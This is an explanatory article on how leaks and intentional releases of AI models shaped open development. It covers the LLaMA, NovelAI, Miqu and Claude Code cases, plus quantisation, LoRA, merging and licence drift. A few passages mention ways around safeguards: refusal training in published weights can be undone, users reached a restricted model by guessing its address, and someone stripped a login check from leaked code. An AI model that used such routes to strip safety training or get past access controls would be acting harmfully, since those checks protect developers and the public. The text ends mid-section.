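# How leaks and releases of AI models affect open-source development and the balance between open and closed AI

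## What it means to release or leak a model

An AI model is a large set of numbers, learned from data, and the software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Companies offer many of the best-known models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, only as a service. Users send requests over the internet, and the model stays on the company's computers. Other models are available as files that anyone can download, usually because the company that trained the model chose to publish them, which is called an intentional release. Sometimes the files leak, meaning they spread without the developer's consent, through an error, a breach of terms or theft.

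Programmers, researchers and firms that could never afford to train a large model build on these files, which have become more numerous and better since 2022. More than half of the foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt) offered commercially in 2025 were downloadable, according to *AI openness*, an OECD article. Few downloadable models meet the formal standard for "open source", though people often use that name for all of them. What an outsider can do with a model depends on which of its parts are public and on what terms.

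### The parts of an AI system

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. These files contain most of what a developer pays for in training, but running the model also requires a program that can read them.

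That program is the inference code. For a language model, it splits the input text into short pieces called tokens, converts them to numbers, and uses the weights to calculate, layer by layer, a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Inference code produces nothing useful without weights, and it is rarely secret. The download page for *GLM-5.3*, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu, includes a few lines of code that load the model with Transformers or vLLM, two free programs that run many different models. Someone who obtains weights in a common format therefore needs little beyond suitable hardware. A model with an unfamiliar architecture, the arrangement of its layers, takes more work to run.

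Training code is the software that produced the weights, including the settings for each training run and the programs that filtered the data. It shows other developers the method, but they would still have to supply the data and pay for the computing to produce a comparable model. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot published three pieces of its training infrastructure alongside K3. Other laboratories can study these without running K3.

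Training data lets outsiders look for private, biased or copyrighted material, or train a model of their own. It is more useful when the weights are also available. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a language model made by the American research institute Ai2. Ai2 publishes Olmo's full training data and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers inserted new information into the data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it, which they could not have done with the final weights alone.

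Many products add another program around the model, often called a harness, which turns it into an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. The harness gives the model instructions for using other software, carries out the actions the model requests, returns the results and limits what the model may do. In March 2026, the American company Anthropic accidentally published the source code of the harness for its programming agent, Claude Code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that at least some of the product's abilities come from the harness and that the leak did not expose Claude's weights. A person with only the harness can study its design or attach it to a different model, and the quality of the resulting agent then depends heavily on that model.

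### Degrees of openness

Developers can publish some of these parts and keep the rest, so openness comes in degrees.

| Degree of access | What an outsider gets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Outputs through an app or programming interface, and no files | ChatGPT, Claude |
| Gated research access | Weights, after the developer approves an application, for non-commercial use | Meta's first LLaMA model |
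| Open weights, restrictive licence | Weights for anyone, with conditions on some uses or users | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Weights for anyone and for almost any use | DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| Open-source AI | Weights, training code and detailed information about the data | Ai2's Olmo |

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a hosted service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer also releases the data and training code. The policy paper *Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025) makes a finer distinction, between "publicly available weights" and "open weights". It classifies models partly by what the developer publishes and partly by what others may do with it.

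The restrictive licences of 2026 mainly affect large companies that sell access to models. Under the K3 licence, which Willison quotes, such a business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of the model if its revenue exceeds 20 million dollars in twelve months. Zhipu's threshold for GLM-5.3 is much higher. Only an organisation with annual revenue above 10 billion dollars must go through a security review before offering the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. Neither condition would have much effect on a small firm or a hobbyist.

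News coverage often blurs these distinctions. Lv called K3 open source and wrote that it came under a "modified MIT licence", named after a short, very permissive licence common in software. That description better fits the licence of the earlier Kimi K2. As Willison points out, the K3 licence no longer uses the "modified MIT" name, and Moonshot's own materials consistently use "open weight".

A licence also doesn't determine whether a person can use the model in practice. *Beyond Release* (2025) therefore separates release from access, because an open-weight model that needs a lot of computing power may be out of reach for many researchers, and a good interface can help ordinary users more than a download link. K3, for example, is 1.56 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. On the day the weights came out, the marketplace OpenRouter offered K3 from seven hosting companies,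 most of them at Moonshot's own price. Many people who use an open-weight model therefore do so through a hosted service. But they can change hosts, or move the model to their own machines if they can afford them, while users of a closed model need the developer's agreement to do either.

### The open-source standard

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition carries over four freedoms from software: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To provide these freedoms, a developer has to supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person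 to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The data information requirement is the contested part because it does not oblige a developer to publish all the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says a developer must share data that it may legally pass on, say where to find data that is public or for sale, and describe in detail data that it cannot share, such as health records. Critics want all the data published, arguing that anything less compromises transparency and makes full reproduction impossible. The Initiative replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data and shut it out of fields like medicine. Under its compromise, a model can qualify as open source even if outsiders never see some of its training data.

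Even so, few prominent models qualify. Volunteers tested existing models against the definition, and Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2 (Meta), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) and Grok (Elon Musk's companies) failed because they lacked required parts, had incompatible terms, or both. The Initiative presents these results as part of the drafting process and does not certify models.

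A later report, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, also found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined supplied the data information the definition requires. The caption to that finding confuses the standard slightly by listing the ten criteria of the Initiative's older definition for software, which has no rule about training data. The sample of notable releases also leaves out less famous models that meet a high standard of openness. Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code. The European Open Source AI Index, which scores models separately on features including data, weights, training code and documentation, lists a Swiss model called Apertus next to Olmo. Full openness is therefore feasible, but the models that attract the most attention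 do not have it.

A permissive licence does not show how much of a model the developer has released. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence the Initiative has approved, but that this is not enough to meet its definition of open source AI. The licence covers what the developer published, which may not include the data or training code. The Initiative argues that outsiders who have only the weights can adapt a model but cannot repeat its training or find out where a bias entered.

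### How leaks differ from intentional releases

The clearest difference between a release and a leak is the legal right to use the model. An intentional release comes with a licence, so people can legally use the model if they follow its terms, while a leak comes with no licence. A company that builds a product on leaked source code is using a copyrighted work without permission and risks a lawsuit. Weights are a harder case because the law has not settled whether copyright covers them, and the Open Source Initiative's definition deliberately leaves the question open. If copyright does not cover weights, a developer whose weights leak has to rely on other grounds, such as contract or trade-secret law. The same uncertainty applies to the conditions in open-weight licences.

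A developer that publishes a model also normally provides instructions, test results and some account of how it built the model. K3, for example, came with a detailed technical report. People who receive leaked files have to work out for themselves what the files do, as engineers did with Claude Code. LLaMA, the language model that Meta opened to approved researchers in February 2023, falls between the two. Its weights leaked the following month, but Meta had already published the inference code (Young, 2026, *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*), so people who downloaded the weights could also get the code to run the model.

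A downloaded model does not change by itself. After an intentional release, the developer may publish corrections or a successor, and users decide whether to switch. A leak gives the public one version with no promise of another. The Claude Code leak, for example, consisted of version 2.1.88, and Anthropic had no obligation to explain or fix it for anyone outside the company.

After a release or a leak, a developer can take down its own copy but can do little about anyone else's. Anthropic promptly removed the leaked package, but by then people had forked the code (made their own copies of it) more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. After a leak, a developer can still demand that public websites delete the material, a right it would have given up by releasing the material under a permissive licence. Such demands make copies harder to find and discourage established companies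 from using them, but they don't affect copies on private hard drives.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

Weights are ordinary data files. Anyone who downloads them has a complete copy, which runs without any connection to the developer, on a machine the developer may not know about. Some commercial software checks with its maker's server before it starts, so the maker can switch it off. Weights contain no such check, and if a developer built one into the inference code, users could run the weights with other software. Anyone who has the files can also pass them on. If the developer deletes the original page, existing copies still work, but new users have to find the files elsewhere.

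A closed model runs on computers its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a failed safeguard, or take the model offline. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that publishing the weights permanently ends all of this. Training that makes a model refuse harmful requests remains in the weights, but people who hold them can often undo it easily. AISI also counts permanence among the benefits of open weights, because no provider can alter or retire a model that users have on their own machines.

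A developer therefore has to do safety testing before it publishes a model's weights. Zhipu added two weeks of tests before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's skill in cybersecurity. Moonshot announced K3 some weeks before it published the weights, and until 27 July 2026 it could still have decided not to publish them.

### Fine-tuning, quantisation and distillation

People can also use public weights to build other models, called derivatives. One way is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, so one base model can have many derivatives.

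Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on smaller hardware, usually with some loss of accuracy. Many models use sixteen bits per weight, while the K3 download averages about four and a half.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. It does not require the other model's weights, so a developer can distil a closed model through its ordinary paid service, whether or not the terms of use allow it.

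### Main events, 2022 to 2026

- August 2022: Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator (intentional release).
- February 2023: Meta opened the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers (gated access).
- March 2023: Copies of the LLaMA weights spread to the general public (leak).
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model (intentional release).
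- August 2025: OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models (intentional release).
- March 2026: Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code by mistake (leak; code only).
- July 2026: Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 (intentional release).
- August 2026: Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 (intentional release).

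## What the LLaMA, Claude Code and other leaks did

Most of the evidence on how developers use leaked AI material comes from four cases. Model weights leaked from NovelAI in 2022, Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, and Anthropic exposed the code of Claude Code in 2026. People built very different things with the copies, and some of these would have appeared without a leak.

### LLaMA's first weeks

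On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the files under a non-commercial licence. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger, on most benchmarks (standard tests of ability).

About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole family of models, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central copy to remove. Others put the weights on GitHub, where programmers share code, and on Hugging Face, where they share models. Meta responded with takedown requests.

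The larger models still needed expensive hardware. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that uses quantisation to run LLaMA on an Apple laptop. Reducing the 13-billion-parameter model from sixteen bits per weight to four cut its size from about 26 gigabytes to just under 8. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the smallest model on a laptop that night and the 13-billion one the next morning, which he had expected to be years away. By 13 March other people had the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and on a phone, but at roughly 10 and 26 seconds per token respectively, it was too slow to be of much practical use.

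LLaMA was a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned it to follow them, partly with another company's model, and announced the result, Alpaca, in mid-March. They held back the weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta. At the end of the month, a group from several American universities announced Vicuna, which they had fine-tuned on people's conversations with ChatGPT. To respect Meta's licence, the group published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, which users had to add to the original weights to get a working model. In principle, this limited Vicuna to people Meta had approved, but anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could also combine the two.

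These projects depended on the leak to different degrees. University researchers could get LLaMA from Meta, so Alpaca and Vicuna needed only the gated release. Llama.cpp contained no weights, and a programmer with approved access could have written it. The leak let a large number of hobbyists try these programs at home and improve them. Three weeks after Meta's announcement, *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023), a post by the model-hosting company Replicate, noted how much people had already built around weights that few of them could have obtained legitimately.

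It is not always clear whether a project used the leaked copy of LLaMA or a legitimate one. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned LLaMA into a chatbot that people prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately, although the chatbot looked like a typical product of the leak.

### From LLaMA to Llama 2

In July 2023 Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. According to a popular account, the leak pushed Meta to do this. The timing fits, and the leak had shown Meta how much outsiders would do with its models. Meta also had less to lose from an open release, since its research licence had failed to keep the first model within a chosen group.

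However, Meta was sharing weights before LLaMA. In 2022 it released its OPT language models, with the smaller versions open to download and the largest available to researchers on request. It also had business reasons to publish with or without a leak. The leak may have brought the decision forward or made it easier, but the fact that the decision came after the leak does not show that the leak caused it.

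Willison had predicted in March that, unless Meta relaxed its terms, LLaMA would mainly prove that a language model could run on home hardware, and people would then move to something else. Meta did relax them, and developers could use their LLaMA tools with a model that was legal for companies to use. Meta later counted more than 30 million downloads of LLaMA-based models through Hugging Face, but that figure includes the officially released models, so it is weak evidence of the leak's own effect.

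### Habibi's estimate of the effect on research

In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), the economist Mahyar Habibi tried to measure how much LLaMA stimulated research. The study used weekly counts of GitHub contributions, mostly code changes, over 21 weeks around 24 February 2023. It followed about 6,400 people who had worked on the code for papers about language models, excluding Meta employees, and compared them with about 4,800 contributors to popular projects not directly related to AI.

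The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among the language-model researchers, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Habibi measured each person's activity against their own average before the release. The main estimate is a rise of 120%, the equivalent of going from 10 contributions a week to 22, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82 to 159%. Across different methods and time periods, the estimates run from 40 to 140%. Researchers in universities and in industry both became more active, but in public code the increase was clear only among academics.

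Habibi rightly makes no strong causal claim. Language-model researchers were already becoming more active than the comparison group before LLaMA, although adjusting for a straight-line trend did not lower the estimate. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March may also have contributed to the rise. When Habibi ended the count a day earlier, the rise was smaller but still statistically significant, and the daily figures show no jump after the release.

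ChatGPT is harder to rule out. OpenAI had launched it in November 2022, and its influence on the field was still growing. On 1 March 2023, five days after Meta announced LLaMA, OpenAI began letting programmers build on ChatGPT's model through a paid interface. Either ChatGPT's growing influence or the new interface could have made language-model researchers busier without affecting programmers outside AI as much. The comparison group therefore gives only a rough idea of what would have happened that spring without LLaMA.

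The selection of researchers may also inflate the result. Habibi collected the list of papers in January 2024, so the researchers may include some who started working on language models only after LLaMA appeared. Their activity would have risen over 2023 whatever drew them to the subject. Percentages also exaggerate the change for people who had done very little before, though Habibi still found an increase in raw counts.

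The study also cannot separate the effect of the leak from that of the events around it. Habibi treats 24 February as the day Meta open-sourced LLaMA. The main estimates leave out the following seven days, and the BitTorrent link appeared around the end of that week, so almost all of the "after" period follows the announcement, the start of gated access and the leak. Habibi attributes a fall in activity during the omitted week to researchers trying out the new model, but only people approved by Meta should have had the weights then. The study also covers people who had worked on research papers, many of whom could have applied to Meta for access. It largely misses the hobbyists, for whom the leak made the most difference.

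### NovelAI and Miqu

In October 2022, before the LLaMA leak, an intruder broke into the systems of NovelAI, an American company that sold access to an image generator. NovelAI had made the generator by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on anime-style pictures and had launched it only days earlier. The intruder copied the weights and some of the company's code, and the files spread through BitTorrent. Hobbyists then merged the weights with those of other models, combining their numbers to make new models. Many of the anime models that became popular over the following months descended from NovelAI's, often without acknowledgment. After a few rounds of merging, a user could easily download such a model without knowing that it came from stolen weights.

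At the end of January 2024 an anonymous account posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and testers noticed that it behaved much like the models of Mistral, a French company. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. It was an older model that Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the poster might credit Mistral, but did not demand its removal. Only quantised (compressed) versions had leaked, so developers converted them back to a format suited to fine-tuning, though they could not restore the lost accuracy. They then made merged and fine-tuned versions, several of which became popular for writing fiction.

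Some leaked models were already partly open. NovelAI had built its model on Stable Diffusion and Mistral had built its on Llama 2, and the weights of both base models had been published on purpose. Hobbyists already had programs for running Stable Diffusion and Llama 2, so they could use the leaked models quickly.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released a routine update of Claude Code that contained an internal debugging file. The file pointed to an archive on the company's cloud storage, which anyone could download. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by a company that sells a competing coding agent, reported that the archive held about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that human error in packaging caused the leak and that no customer data or credentials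 were exposed.

Programmers who read the code found 44 switches for unreleased features, including an agent that keeps working in the background. They also found a defence against distillation, which adds descriptions of fake tools to some requests in order to spoil any data a competitor collects. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* pointed out that none of this showed how the models themselves work.

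Anthropic had made a similar mistake in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its original source code, as Fortune (2026) reported. One developer extracted the code, removed the login requirement and published the result as OpenAGI. Anthropic (2025) sent GitHub a takedown notice that March, and GitHub removed a network of 15 repositories.

The 2026 leak was on a much larger scale. Kilo counted about 82,000 forks of the main copy before the takedown. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories at Anthropic's request, including some that contained no leaked material. PiunikaWeb (2026) cited the developer Theo Browne, whose fork held only a proposed edit to one of Claude Code's instruction files. After complaints, Anthropic partly retracted its request.

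By then the programmer Sigrid Jin had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to rewrite the leaked program in another programming language. The rewrite, claw-code, got 50,000 GitHub stars in about two hours and later passed 100,000, though stars are like bookmarks and measure attention rather than use. A later version in a third language had about 20,000 lines, a small fraction of the original, so it reproduced the basic design but not most of the product.

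The rewrite's legal position is uncertain. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, argued that copyright probably doesn't cover a rewrite in another language, but this is debatable because copyright generally extends to translations of a work. The project called itself a clean-room rewrite, which normally means the programmers never saw the original code. That is hard to reconcile with Kilo's account of how Jin made it. Anthropic's own copyright claim may also have a weakness, because Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had said that Claude Code wrote all of his recent contributions to it, and American courts have so far not granted copyright to work that a machine produced on its own.

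### Whether open coding agents changed

The best evidence on this comes from *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which used the leaked code itself. The study examined the source code of eleven agent programs and, for those studied before, compared the April and July versions. It found a great deal of copying from Claude Code. In April, Claude Code had stood out for its hooks, points where users can insert their own commands. By July, nine of the eleven programs had hooks, and Codex, whose code is open, used Claude Code's exact names for them. Among independent open-source agents, OpenHands adopted Claude Code's plugin format, and OpenCode could read Claude Code's folder of "skills", which are written instructions for particular tasks.

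Most of this copying did not need a leak. Users have to know the names of hooks and the format of plugins to write their own, so Anthropic publishes them. OpenHands also copied the way Claude Code divides its instructions to the model into fixed and changing parts, which saves money because the service can reuse the fixed part. This division is harder to see from outside, so it is more likely to have come from the leak. But developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code well before March 2026, as Axios noted, and OpenHands could have learned of the division from their work. The earlier snapshots in the study date from April, after the leak, so they can't reliably show what the programs were like before it.

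User numbers are just as hard to interpret. OpenCode launched in June 2025 and had 650,000 monthly users within five months and 7.5 million after a year, according to AI Central's *Escape Velocity*. The leak falls within that period, but so does January 2026, when Anthropic stopped OpenCode and similar programs from using its Claude subscriptions. daily.dev's *Why 157,000 developers are hedging against Anthropic with OpenCode* attributes the surge of interest in OpenCode to the resulting backlash.

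The leaked code may also have been worth less than its size suggests. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested versions of Claude Code on 45 tasks, all with the same model, Claude Opus 5. A recent version passed 35 or 36 tasks, and a version a year older passed 34. The versions differed mainly in cost. If a year of Anthropic's own improvements made so little difference to the number of tasks passed, a competitor could hardly expect to gain much by copying them.

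The code may work poorly with another company's model. *kw-bench* (2026) ran several agent programs on the same work with models other than their own, and found that Claude Code sent 6.8 million characters of tool output to the model, compared with 291,000 for OpenCode. Claude Code also turned PDF documents into images, which suits Claude because it can read them, but can slow down or confuse a different model. Someone who connected the leaked program to an open-weight model would have to change such features first.

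Some effects of the Claude Code leak are easier to trace. One user reported using the leaked code to find and fix a bug that was wasting tokens. Competitors learned of features that Anthropic had built but not announced. Researchers could study a leading commercial agent in detail, whereas a comparable study had left out Claude Code because its source was not public. These gains were limited to knowledge about one product, and were smaller than what LLaMA gave people who had no comparable model to run at home.

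### Later reports of leaked weights

Since Miqu, people have used the word "leak" for several different things. In July 2024 copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B circulated about a day before Meta published the model, which made almost no difference to what people could build. In April 2026 a group of users got into Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, reportedly by guessing where it was located online. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) called the incident a leak, but Anthropic could cut off the group's access, and there is no indication that they copied the model's weights.

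The anonymous Hugging Face account burner22 presents the files in *numbat* as part of an unfinished Anthropic model with about 14 trillion weights, but nobody has verified this. The name "numbat" is not evidence that the files are genuine, because the Claude Code leak had already made it public. The page lists only the first of 772 weight files, which would not be enough to run the model even if it were genuine.

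### What would have happened without the leaks

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion deliberately in August 2022, whereas LLaMA leaked. People generated images with it on their own computers, and developers modified the model and built new tools for it, such as ControlNet, which lets a user fix the outlines of an image or the pose of a figure. Willison and Replicate both likened LLaMA's first weeks to this period, citing three conditions that a model can meet without a leak: each model ran on ordinary hardware, was good enough to be useful, and was open enough to modify.

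Availability alone does not explain LLaMA's influence either. Language models such as GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM were already free to download but had not set off anything similar. BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, was far too large for a home computer. LLaMA's smaller versions were unusually capable for their size because of how Meta had trained them, not because they leaked.

Without the LLaMA leak, universities would probably still have made Alpaca and Vicuna, but most hobbyists would have had to wait, perhaps only briefly, for a similar model. In May 2023 the American company MosaicML published MPT-7B, which was about as good as the smallest LLaMA and had a licence that allowed commercial use. The larger Falcon models from Abu Dhabi followed within weeks, and Llama 2 in July. Judging by these dates, the leak gave hobbyists a head start of two to five months. The head start could have been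 longer, since excitement over LLaMA may have encouraged these competitors to publish.

By the same reasoning, the Miqu leak probably had a small effect. Mistral had published another strong model, Mixtral, the month before, and Meta released the more capable Llama 3 less than three months later. The NovelAI leak may have had a more lasting effect within its niche. The openly released anime model that hobbyists already had, Waifu Diffusion, was not as good, and NovelAI was selling its model and had no evident plan to give it away.

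A leak makes the most difference when the developer would otherwise have kept the material private and nobody else was about to publish an equivalent. The Claude Code leak met the first condition but only partly met the second, because capable open agents already existed.

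## How one set of weights becomes thousands of models

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of their examples is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM with 146 known derivatives. Thirteen quantised copies and five fine-tuned models came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 derivatives descend from two of the fine-tuned models.

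The true number of derivatives is probably higher. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that people add more than 100,000 models to Hugging Face each month and that fewer than 30% of the models there name a parent. Most derivatives come from a few fairly cheap operations, which different people carry out one after another.

### Conversion and quantisation

Developers usually publish weights in a format meant for data-centre GPUs, the graphics chips on which most AI models run. To use a model on a laptop, someone first has to convert the files for a program such as llama.cpp, which brought LLaMA to home computers in March 2023. Conversion alone only rearranges the files, but people usually quantise the weights at the same time, because memory is what most home computers lack. A simple formula gives the space the weights need:

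memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion weights, also called parameters. At sixteen bits each, they take up 130 gigabytes, which requires several data-centre GPUs. Reducing them to four bits each cuts this to 32.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a well-equipped personal computer.

Four bits can represent only sixteen different values. The program therefore divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If the scale is 0.1, the program stores a weight of 0.234 as the whole number 2 and reads it back as 0.2. These rounding errors make quantised models lose some accuracy, and the loss grows quickly below four bits.

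The scales take up space too, which helps explain why the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA came to almost 8 gigabytes at four bits rather than 6.5. A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

Quantised copies are mainly for people who want to use a model, and developers rarely build further models from them. A few groups now specialise in making quantised copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that three groups that repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads from Hugging Face. Among the most popular models, quantised ones rose from about 1% of downloads in 2023 to 12% in 2025.

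### Shared serving software

Llama.cpp suits a single user at home. It can put part of a model in the GPU's fast memory and the rest in ordinary memory, which is slower but cheaper. vLLM is for servers that answer many people at once. It assigns memory to each request in small pieces as the text grows, so less goes unused. This lets a server process two to four times as much text with similar delays, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026).

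The payments company Stripe cut the cost of running its models by 73% after it moved to open models on vLLM, according to UC Today, which cited an earlier edition of Mozilla's report. Stripe handled 50 million requests a day with a third of the GPUs it had used before. Some of the saving may come from the choice of models rather than vLLM.

Kimi K3 is an example of how this software develops. Most of K3's layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing record of every earlier token, which makes very long texts practical to process. But servers save work by reusing the stored record when two requests begin with the same text, and vLLM's method for this did not suit K3's summaries. vLLM (2026) announced that Moonshot had contributed code for the problem before publishing the weights. vLLM's developers changed how the program stores this information, and other models with a similar design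 now benefit.

*Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the vLLM team, also describes how several groups improved the same piece of code. Moonshot published FlashKDA, which runs K3's unusual layers quickly on GPUs. The vLLM team added it to their program and made it work on more kinds of chip. Shikhar Mishra, an independent contributor, then made it faster on Nvidia's H100 and published the result. Within a day the team had tested his changes on newer chips and added them to vLLM, where anyone, including Moonshot, is free to use them.

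Inferact, the company that wrote the announcement with the vLLM team, contributed a small helper model for K3. The helper predicts several tokens ahead, and K3 checks them in a single pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. For a single user on sixteen GPUs, this raised the speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second.

Not everyone benefits from such work. K3 runs poorly on Nvidia's older Hopper chips, partly because nobody has written the necessary code for them, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*. The chipmaker AMD gets its best K3 results with its own program, ATOM, so customers who use vLLM will not get the same speed unless AMD contributes its improvements to vLLM.

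### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. For each weight, the computer also has to store several numbers that record how to change it, so fine-tuning can take several times as much memory as running the model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. It leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, or tables of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA represents the change to this matrix as the product of two thin ones:

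new matrix = W + B × A

Here W is the original matrix. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 32,768 numbers, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the original 16.8 million. Multiplying B by A gives a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which the program can add to W.

The low rank that makes this saving possible also limits how varied the change to the weights can be. LoRA usually works well for teaching a model a style, a format or a narrow task, but it is less suited to teaching large amounts of new knowledge.

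Someone who trains a LoRA can publish just the two thin matrices, in a small file called an adapter, which users add to their own copy of the base model. Most derivatives of generative models on Hugging Face are adapters. About half of the derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4 were adapters, and the share grew with later image models.

QLoRA combines this method with quantisation. It keeps the base model at four bits and trains the adapter at higher precision, so the frozen weights of a 65-billion-parameter model take up 32.5 gigabytes during training instead of 130. Folding the adapter into the four-bit weights is difficult because the combined values usually fall between the sixteen permitted ones, and rounding them again can undo some of the training. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes newer methods that take the final four-bit model into account during training. These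 methods have become more useful now that developers publish models such as gpt-oss and K3 already in four-bit form.

### Merging

People can also combine several fine-tuned models without any further training. The simplest method, task arithmetic, subtracts the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model and adds the differences back to the base:

merged weight = base weight + λ × (sum of the differences)

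The number λ scales the changes added to the base model. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in a version for medicine and 0.48 in a version for programming. The differences from the base are +0.03 and −0.02, so with λ at 1 the merged weight is 0.51.

Merging models weight by weight works only if they all come from the same base, since a weight in one model has no counterpart in an unrelated one. *MERGE³* (2025), which merged models on consumer GPUs, therefore used fine-tuned versions of a single model, Mistral-7B.

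A merged model can perform better than the models it combines. *QEFT* (2024) gives the example of Stable-Platypus2. Its makers trained a LoRA adapter on Llama 2 and added it to StableBeluga, a model other people had made from Llama 2 with different data. The merged model scored higher than either model had on its own.

It is unclear how often this happens. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six merging methods on four small Llama and Qwen models. For each model, it merged between two and twelve public fine-tuned versions at a time and evaluated the results on sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model, and its average gain was generally under 1%. The more elaborate methods, which try to remove conflicts between the models, made little difference.

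Merging was once very popular with hobbyists, and many merged language models had more users than the models they were made from. But Longpre and colleagues found that merged models' share of downloads among the most popular models fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025. If a typical merge improves a model by less than 1%, people have little reason to download it instead of a newer base model.

### What gets lost in republication

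Anyone who uploads a derivative chooses its licence label. Laufer and colleagues compared about 320,000 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the derivative had a different licence from its parent in 15% of them. Most of these changes loosened the terms. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires people to pass its conditions on to anyone who receives a derivative, but uploaders often replaced it with the Apache or MIT licence, which has no such conditions.

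A person who fine-tunes a model usually has no right to remove the original developer's conditions. A company that trusts the license label on a derivative could break the base model's terms without knowing it. Uploaders who drop these conditions may not have read them, or may not expect anyone to enforce them.

Descriptions also get shorter, with a parent's about twice as long as its derivative's on average. About 30% of derivatives have automatically generated text in their descriptions. After several generations, it can be hard to find out what data went into a model or what its makers tested.

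### Whether derivatives beat the originals

Jin and colleagues compared 189 official releases from American and Chinese developers with 1,792 derivatives, using scores from Hugging Face's public leaderboard between April 2023 and March 2025. The leaderboard covered six benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and the ability to follow instructions. They divided the models into three size classes (below 10 billion parameters, 10 to 30 billion, and 30 billion or more) and tracked the best score in each class month by month.

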